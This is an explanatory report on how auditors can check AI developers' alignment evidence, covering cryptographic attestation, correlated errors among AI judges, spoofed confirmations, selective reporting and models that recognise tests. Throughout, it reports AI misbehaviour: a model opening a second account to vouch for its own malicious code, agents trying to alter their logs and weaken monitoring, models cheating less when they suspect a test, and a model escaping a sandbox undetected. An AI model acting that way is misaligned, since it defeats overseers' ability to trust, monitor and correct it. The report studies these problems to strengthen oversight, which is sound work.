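A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the developer keep its data secret, but proving every step of a large run is far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system from 2024 that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The GPT-2 run took 18,000 steps. At 882 seconds per step, the proof would take six months, without accounting for GPT-2 being about 12 times as large as the image model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs also reveal the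 training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Researchers have had more success with fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further. Proving one training step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a scheme that needs less computation. The developer commits to intermediate results during training, and an enclave later repeats a random sample of the work. Xia and colleagues report that this slows training by 11–36%. The scheme looks like the most practical option for now, though it again requires the auditor to trust a chip.

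| Method | What the auditor can verify | What the developer has to reveal | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | These weights got this score on this test | No weights, if the chip is sound | 1–3% slower on B200 chips (Asad and Grunseid) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The same, without trusting a chip maker | The model's architecture | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters (Liang and colleagues) |
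| Checks on a training record | Most of the declared data went into these weights | Data, code and weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated training (Choi and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | Each step followed the declared procedure | The training procedure | About 1,000 times as long as the step itself (Xia and colleagues) |

### What a genuine result leaves open

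If every check on the monitoring test succeeds, the auditor knows that these exact weights switched off the monitor in none of the 1,000 tasks. But South and colleagues wrote that a verifiable evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the tasks are obviously artificial, the model may behave well because it recognises a test. If the scoring code overlooks one way of switching off the monitor, the chip will sign the wrong score. And if another AI system grades the model's work, the attestation can identify the grader but can't show that it graded correctly.

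A model can get a perfect score on a good test and still fail on rare occasions. If it switches off the monitor in 0.3% of tasks, it has about a 5% chance of never doing so in a 1,000-task test, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If customers gave that model a million similar tasks a day, it would switch off the monitor about 3,000 times a day. Real tasks may also be longer than the test tasks or involve different tools.

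The attestation also does not establish that this was the developer's only attempt, since the developer could have left worse results out of the log. An auditor can prevent this for its own test by keeping the tasks secret and taking part in every run.

Claims that something did *not* happen face the same difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also suggests using hardware to verify that a developer stayed below a limit on computing power, but a chip can attest only to its own work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, trusted by both sides, that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI computers. Using it would avoid relying on the chip maker and could expose unreported work on those computers, but not on a group that the auditor doesn't know about.

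These methods also can't make a weak test stronger. In the earlier example, passing the test divides the odds that a model has hidden aims by only 1.1. An attestation that proves the model passed doesn't increase that factor.

### Why a proof checked in Lean is different

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that people can rely on without trusting the AI, because a program called Lean checks every step against a small set of logical rules. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if the AI that wrote it was trying to deceive its readers.

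Readers still have to trust Lean's core program and check that the formal statement means what its author says. A theorem supposedly about all even numbers might cover only those below 100. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a mathematician would have to notice the restriction. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

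A zero-knowledge proof has the same advantage, because its validity doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever produced it, but it proves something much less useful. It proves an exact statement about a single event, such as that these weights gave this output for this input. An auditor needs to confirm that the model doesn't pursue aims its developers did not intend, and nobody knows how to write that as a formal statement.

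An auditor could try a narrower rule, such as "no input of 512 tokens makes the model write the command that switches off its monitor". This is precise enough to prove or disprove. But if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁶⁰ such inputs, which is too many to test. The auditor would need an argument about the weights that covers every input, which neither attestations nor zero-knowledge proofs of individual runs provide. Even if someone proved the rule, the model might still be able to switch off the monitor with a different command.

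## Can one AI system serve as an independent check on another?

Most claims about a model's behaviour have no formal proof that a program like Lean could check, so someone has to read the evidence, and there is far more of it than people could get through. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins by its models, Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

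AI reviewers are also cheap and thorough, and an auditor who didn't use AI would leave most of the evidence unread. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the AI reviewer that found the most errors cost about 30 cents per scientific paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), several expert scientists who compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals noted that the AI systems had checked the code more thoroughly.

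### Who runs the checker, and what does it miss?

A second AI system can be independent in two ways. Independence of ownership depends on who runs it, including who chooses what it reads, writes its instructions and sees its answers first. Independence of error depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the system whose work it checks.

Suppose Anthropic asked an OpenAI model to review its safety tests. That model might notice flaws that Claude misses, but Anthropic's staff would choose the transcripts and could discard an unwelcome review. An auditor should therefore treat the review as evidence produced by Anthropic, much like the work of a management's expert. If the auditor ran Claude on the same transcripts instead, the auditor would see every answer, but Claude might overlook whatever Anthropic's Claude-based monitors had overlooked, and the answers might come from Anthropic's servers.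 An auditor can reduce both problems by running another developer's open-weight model on its own computers.

Even then, the AI reviewer is not a confirming party, because it has only the files it receives and can't find any incriminating transcripts the developer has removed. An auditor who uses AI this way is performing inspection, or reperformance if the AI reruns the tests.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

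Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But some flaws may be hard for both. The error correlation, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one checker's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. If each checker misses a share p of the flaws, then

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1−p).

The first term, p², is the share of flaws both checkers would miss if their errors were independent. If they missed exactly the same flaws, that share would be p, so shared weaknesses can add at most p − p², or p(1−p). The correlation, r, is the fraction of this maximum that occurs. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, both checkers miss the same 5.5% of flaws, which is 1% plus half of 9%.

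| Error correlation | Flaws that both miss | Of 100 flaws the first checker missed, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker is still useful because it nearly halves the number of missed flaws. But its approval is much weaker evidence than it would be if the two checkers' errors were independent. If both checkers always approve sound work, the second approval divides the odds of a remaining flaw by only about 1.8, compared with ten for independent errors. A second AI system is therefore more useful for finding flaws than for showing that none remain.

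### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. An AI judge that shares a model's wrong answer will mark it as correct, so the judges in this study overrated models less accurate than themselves.

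In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this effect with nine judges and 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's large Qwen models judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model, made by Meta, 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike.

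More recent measurements suggest that this problem has persisted. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The formula gives a similar figure, about 7.4, for two judges with this correlation that are each wrong 8% of the time. The researchers estimate that the three judges provided as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

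Larger panels do not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

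Models can make the same errors without thinking alike, because some questions are hard for everyone and some answer keys are wrong. Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only a small part of the AI panel's shortfall. Human panels also provided about twice as many effective votes as the AI panel. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. Human forecasters also get surprising events wrong, so such events can't explain the whole difference.

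None of these tasks involved searching transcripts for signs of hidden aims, where the correlation could be higher or lower. An auditor should measure that correlation instead of assuming that models from different companies are independent.

### Judges that favour their own work

A model may also be too lenient with work that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them. This was true even of a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

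Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar preference for answers from related models. They had models from four open-weight families make 9,312 judgments, none about a model's own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Familiarity is one likely reason, because judges could predict text from their own family more easily. A bias of this size would rarely let a terrible answer pass, but it could turn a narrow fail into a pass.

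How a developer presents work to a model can affect the model's judgment more than naming the author does. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. When a model rated code in a new conversation, it scored a working change above a failing one 99% of the time. When it rated its own code in the same response that produced it, the figure fell to 89%. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own earlier work. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

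Starting a new conversation is therefore an easy safeguard, although it doesn't remove a preference for familiar text. The bias was also weaker when models reviewed actions that another system had produced, so a developer that tests its monitor on a fixed set of other systems' mistakes may overestimate how well the monitor will catch its own mistakes.

### Traits that pass between related models

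Two models may also share a trait because one learned from the other. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and used the rest to train a "student" copy of the same original model. The student often came to prefer the teacher's animal, even though it had trained only on numbers.

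Researchers have since disagreed about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found the effect strongest with the smallest add-ons. With one of these, the student of a teacher model that preferred cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when training could change every weight. But the paper also reported the effect without LoRA when training used much more data, so LoRA isn't necessary for it.

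A shared origin matters more. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differed in known ways. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 44% by learning from the unrelated answers of a teacher built from the same model. A student built from a different model did not improve.

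An AI judge can pass a trait to another model through its scores alone. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to write invented words or numbers that an AI judge would score highly. The judge had a favourite animal, and in 17 of 46 valid experiments the trained model's preferences moved detectably towards it. The shifts were small, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family than the trained model.

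These experiments mostly concerned harmless preferences, so they don't show that a hidden aim would spread as easily. They still give an auditor a reason to ask which models a checker was built from or trained on. Two products from different companies may both derive from the same open-weight model, or one may have been trained on the other's answers. If an older model helps to train a newer one and then checks it, the two may share the trait the auditor is looking for. The correlation between their errors on ordinary questions would not reveal this, because two models that were both disposed to conceal the same flaw would fail to report it every time, even if their other errors were unrelated.

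### Mutual review in a team of copies

A reviewer can also fail because it treats a problem as somebody else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that would decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

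With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 35 to 36 points for two other models and small for the two least capable. The researchers then tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

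The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first, then make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change any file. This coder was another copy of the same model, so the teams had not failed for lack of ability. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, notice the harm and try to fix it, and these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the behaviours by reading the transcripts and had to support each label with a quotation, but the explanation still depends on a Claude model's judgement.

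An auditor who divides a safety case among many AI reviewers could have the same problem. Each might approve its own part and leave it to another to check whether the parts support the conclusion. One reviewer should be responsible for the whole claim and have access to all the evidence.

### What makes a second checker more independent?

Choosing a model from a different company is not enough to make its errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, almost the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel became slightly less independent, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

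Adding a weaker model can help more than adding a second strong one. In Hossain's tests, the correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, though the small models were wrong 34% of the time. Suppose a checker that misses 10% of flaws is paired with one that misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07. For unequal miss rates, p(1−p) in the formula becomes √(p(1−p)·q(1−q)), where q is the partner's miss rate. Both checkers then miss about 4.4% of flaws, compared with 5.5% for two strong checkers with a correlation of 0.5.

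This works only if the auditor follows up every objection. When the models voted, a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models alone were right 93.3% of the time, because the weaker models could outvote the stronger ones. A weak checker may also raise many false alarms, or it can be too weak to be useful. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two specialised open-weight reviewers found less than 3% of the errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers.

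Using a different method can also make a check more independent. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), AI systems translated programming tasks into precise formal descriptions. When two descriptions of a task were both wrong, they had the same error 25% of the time if they were written in the same formal language, and 22% of the time if they were written in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figure fell from 10% to 6%. The gains are modest, but an auditor can get them without using another developer's system.

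Instructions can greatly affect how many flaws a checker finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the coding agent Claude Code found 61% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers when it had structured instructions and 29% without them. Part of the gain came from the agent writing and running its own checks of the numbers. An auditor should therefore test a checker with the same instructions and tools it will have in the audit.

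People can provide a more independent check on a small sample. The auditor should draw part of the sample at random from transcripts that every AI checker approved, because any flaw that all the checkers missed will be in those transcripts. If 1% of the approved transcripts contain a flaw that the human reviewers would recognise, a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%.

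Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 cases with trusted answers to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. That is a reasonable start for weak judges, but a judge that is right 92% of the time would make only about eight errors in 100 cases, too few to estimate well how its errors correlate with those of other judges. The auditor would need a larger sample or harder cases.

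### Planting flaws that only the auditor knows about

Serious misbehaviour may be too rare to find in a random sample, but an auditor can create examples. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all 11 systems in the main comparison missed the same seven. If the systems had erred independently, all of them would have missed only about one error in 6,500.

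All seven were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant, and no system asked about it. AI reviewers face the completeness problem too, since it is easier to question what a document contains than to notice what is missing. The scores are approximate because another AI system decided whether each review had found a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

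An auditor of an AI developer could add invented transcripts, some containing sabotage, to the monitors' queue without revealing which ones they are. Suppose the auditor plants 200 transcripts containing sabotage, two monitors miss 20 each, and both miss the same 11. The joint miss rate is 5.5%, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.5. The estimate is rough with so few joint misses, but it is based on the kind of evidence the auditor needs the monitors to read. The auditor should also include harmless transcripts to measure false alarms, which Litvak did not do.

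The planted flaws have to be hard to detect and look real. Litvak's first set was so easy that leading models caught nearly everything. A model that recognises an invented transcript as a test could report the flaw in it but ignore one in a real transcript. The auditor could base the examples on confirmed incidents, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found, and change the details. The checkers' scores would still be little evidence of how well they detect forms of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to plant.

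## How could confirmations of alignment evidence be spoofed?

Planting flaws in the evidence shows how often honest checkers overlook them. An auditor also has to guard against spoofing, or making a false claim look independently confirmed. In financial audits, fraudsters have forged replies, controlled the confirmation channel, recruited the confirming party, arranged for true but misleading answers, and explained away contradictions. Few cases of spoofing are known for alignment evidence, but related incidents suggest how an auditor might notice it.

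### Forged reports and altered logs

No AI developer is publicly known to have forged an outside evaluator's report. The closest example comes from AISI's July 2026 cyber test, in which Mythos 5 opened a second account to vouch for its own malicious code. The project's maintainer saw what looked like two developers agreeing, but Mythos 5 controlled both accounts. The false claim was about code rather than the model's alignment, but a forged evaluation would deceive an auditor in the same way.

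An auditor can catch most forged reports by finding the evaluator's address independently and asking the evaluator for the original. This takes little effort, although a confidentiality agreement may require the evaluator to get the developer's permission first. Comparing the two versions would expose a report that the evaluator never wrote, or one from which someone had removed a paragraph, but not careless work in a genuine report.

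An auditor can't check internal logs with an outside author, because they have none, and AI agents may try to change them. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

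While the agent is working, a developer can send a second copy of each log to storage that the agent can't reach. This makes tampering easier to detect, because the auditor can compare the copies. It takes some engineering and a lot of storage, and it doesn't help if an entry was misleading when the agent first wrote it.

### Evidence that passes through the developer

Most alignment evidence reaches outsiders through the developer. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. No developer is publicly known to have removed damaging records before giving the rest to an evaluator, but records can go missing without dishonesty. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude missed the fourth incident. The search relied on an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. If METR had received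 only what that search found, its record would have been incomplete even though nobody had falsified anything.

An AI system can also misdescribe its own work. AISI compared models' internal reasoning with what they told users, in tests where the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning was inconsistent with its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. AISI was uncertain about the cause. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary work, where there is usually no sabotage to continue, but it is a good reason not to accept a model's own summary of a test.

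The auditor should therefore draw samples from the original records, not from a selection that the developer or its AI systems prepared. Some runs may be missing if there are gaps in their numbering, or if there seem to be too few of them for the computing power the developer paid for.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for developers and is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but its point about timing is sound. Even an embedded evaluator can't find records that the developer never made. Embedding also requires the developer to share trade secrets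 and the evaluator to commit staff for long periods.

### Evaluators with reasons to please

Controlling the channel doesn't help if the evaluator is willing to mislead the auditor. No AI evaluator is publicly known to have signed a finding that it knew to be false. The FrontierMath affair came closest, because Epoch's contract stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's funding. An evaluator that wants to keep a developer's goodwill can, without lying, choose an easier test, stop looking early or describe a bad result mildly.

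A long series of favourable reports from one evaluator is a warning sign. If one model in five has a fault that a careful evaluator would find, such an evaluator would have only about a 1% chance of giving 20 models in a row a clean report (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). There might be an innocent explanation, such as developers sending this evaluator only their safest models, so the auditor would still have to look at the tests.

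The auditor can also have another evaluator repeat a random tenth of the tests, without telling the original evaluator or the developer in advance which ones. This adds about a tenth to the cost of running the tests, plus the work of arranging access for another organisation. Repeating the tests would expose invented or exaggerated results, but it would not show that a test was too easy. If both evaluators use similar AI graders, they may also make the same mistakes.

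### Publishing the best of many scores

Selective reporting is much better documented, although the main case concerns a model's popularity rather than its alignment. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score and rank. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

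In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and could publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models in the Arena.

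Every score includes some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. The highest of several scores is therefore likely to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling the site. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which operates the site, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two scores overlap. It says any developer could test privately under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It estimates that choosing the best score adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this gain to shrink to zero as new votes come in.

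The researchers' simulations suggested a larger gain, but the paper puts it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

It's possible to calculate how much luck alone contributes. If all the versions are equally good, the best score will on average exceed the true one by

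standard error × average maximum of N standard normal draws,

where the standard error is the typical random error in a score and N is the number of versions. The average maximum is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.2 for 50. Cohere's scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way, so their standard error was about 10. Four times as many votes would halve it to 5.

| Equally good versions tested | Average gain if the standard error is 10 | Average gain if the standard error is 5 |
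|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

With a standard error of 5, the gain from testing 50 versions matches LMArena's estimate. LMArena is therefore right that luck alone gives a modest advantage, which new votes remove. But a developer publishes a safety test result in a system card once, and no new votes follow to remove any luck in it.

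A developer can also learn what a test contains by having its models tested repeatedly. The researchers increased the share of questions they could collect from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three private versions instead of one. In a separate experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test. LMArena objected that this result doesn't show what would happen in the Arena itself, because the related test used an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions. The concern still applies to alignment tests, because a developer that has seen the tasks could train a model to behave well on them without changing its behavior elsewhere.

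The safeguard against selective reporting is a full log of runs. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena planned a milder measure. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

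An alignment evaluator could record each run when it starts and report the total number of runs alongside the results. Developers may object that a public log would reveal unreleased models and discourage them from testing early, when faults are easiest to fix. The evaluator could avoid most of these problems by showing the full log only to the auditor. The log would still omit any runs the developer did privately on its own copy of the test.

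### Releasing a different model from the one tested

Testing many versions and choosing the best can benefit users only if the developer releases that version. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second in the Arena using a version "optimized for conversationality" that Meta had not released to the public. Users became suspicious because the public model seemed worse than models ranked below Maverick.

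A company that sells access to a model can later replace it with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways for a customer to detect this. It mainly concerns companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model. There is no publicly known case of a developer swapping in a less aligned model after a safety test, but an auditor trying to detect such a swap would face the same technical problem.

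Checks that used only the model's text did poorly. In earlier research, a classifier trained to recognise models by their style was right about 98% of the time when the models came from different families. Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to distinguish models from compressed copies of themselves, and it did no better than chance. Asking a model for its name didn't work either, because the company can instruct the model to give a different one.

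A statistical comparison of many answers could detect a complete swap of a large model. But when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, the test flagged a swap about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest company. The paper also describes a company that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each word is more effective, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model and the company has to reveal the probabilities. The researchers concluded that no software method worked reliably against a determined company and that protected chips offered the strongest assurance, although an auditor would then have to rule out forged attestations.

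Text-only checks have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. At those two rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of substitution by ten, and a clean result divides them by three. The researchers tested services that ran open-weight models. An auditor of a closed model would lack the copy needed to judge which answers were unlikely.

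For a public model, the auditor can sample the deployed model by repeating the outside evaluator's questions at random times through an ordinary customer account. This method is cheap, and the developer doesn't know which customer is the auditor, but it doesn't cover internal models and could easily miss a small change in rare behaviour.

### Who settles a contradiction?

No auditor is publicly known to have dropped a serious finding about a model's alignment because the developer explained it away. The Volkswagen diesel case shows how outsiders can deal with such an explanation.

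In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen models on the road. They reported in May 2014 that one had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for repairs. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found little improvement. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to approve the next year's diesel models until Volkswagen could explain why road and laboratory results differed. In September 2015 the company admitted that its cars contained software that recognised the test.

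Volkswagen's first explanation was conceivable, as was the one Wirecard gave EY for the trustee's denial in 2016. The regulators did better than EY because they repeated the measurement and withheld something the company needed.

In an encouraging example from AI, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July 2026 cyber test, and neither had to accept the other's explanation. METR also published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold.

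Auditors could turn this practice into a rule that a developer may propose an explanation for an adverse finding but can't close the matter alone. The auditor would have to test the explanation with evidence from another source, or report the contradiction as unresolved. The rule could delay a release, sometimes because the outside evaluator made a mistake. It also doesn't create new evidence, and often only the developer has the training records that might settle the question.

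### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently when they were being tested, a problem that auditors of bank balances don't have, because the amount of money in an account doesn't change when an auditor asks about it. According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software used the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory, and switched the emissions controls fully on only then. Honest laboratories could therefore measure genuine cars accurately and still get results that were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

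AI models can recognise tests too, without being programmed to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

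A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness influenced Mythos 5.2's choices by having an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. An AI judge then scored each transcript and connected the awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results.

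*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did measure the effect in a related model, Fable 5.2. The researcher gave the model a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it took the shortcut in 7% of runs. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

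The researcher calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. The added sentence might also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case Fable 5.2 was partly following instructions better. But the same model exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, so its low rate of cheating on obvious traps probably made it look more honest than it was.

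### What awareness does to a good result

Suppose a badly aligned model misbehaves in half of the runs it takes to be real work, and a well-aligned model never misbehaves. If neither ever suspects a test, one clean run halves the odds that the model being tested is badly aligned. But suppose both recognise 96% of tests, and the badly aligned model always behaves well in those. It will then pass 98% of test runs (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5), so a clean run divides the odds by only 1.02. Even 100 clean runs divide them by only about 7.5, provided each run has an independent 4% chance of going unrecognised.

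This use of AISI's figure is pessimistic, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not be sure it is being tested. The calculation still shows why awareness weakens a good result without being evidence of deception. The well-aligned model recognises just as many tests, so recognising them does not make bad alignment more likely than it was at the start. Similarly, a car may have a legitimate reason to detect laboratory rollers, such as stopping its stability control from reacting when only two wheels turn. The evidence against Volkswagen was that its cars behaved differently on the road than on the rollers.

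A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is being tested. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the test's developers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. After studying Mythos 5's similar mistake in the AISI test, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. This is sensible because a model that mistakes real systems for a simulation during a test could make the same mistake in real use.

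AISI's 96% figure covers only how often Mythos 5.2 suspected a test while being tested. The auditor also needs to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it did so in 90% of real sessions, its suspicion would barely distinguish tests from real work, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour at work. If it did so in 5%, suspicion would be about 19 times as common in tests, and a badly aligned model could use it to decide when to behave.

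### Tests that resemble ordinary work

The road tests worked because the researchers measured the cars in normal use. An auditor can do something similar by sending test tasks through an ordinary customer account without warning the developer. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or responses from software tools can reveal a test to a model, so the tests have to be realistic. Building a convincing imitation of a company's systems is expensive, and an imitation that worked on one model may not work on the next.

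The auditor can also read a random sample of real sessions. A model may suspect a test there too, but the auditor will see what it did in actual use. Customers have to agree to this, someone has to pay for the reading, and the sample will probably miss rare misbehaviour.

Misbehaviour in such records is also becoming harder to recognise, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings. In an experiment described by 凤凰网科技, AISI had models try to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes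 that required the most complicated actions.

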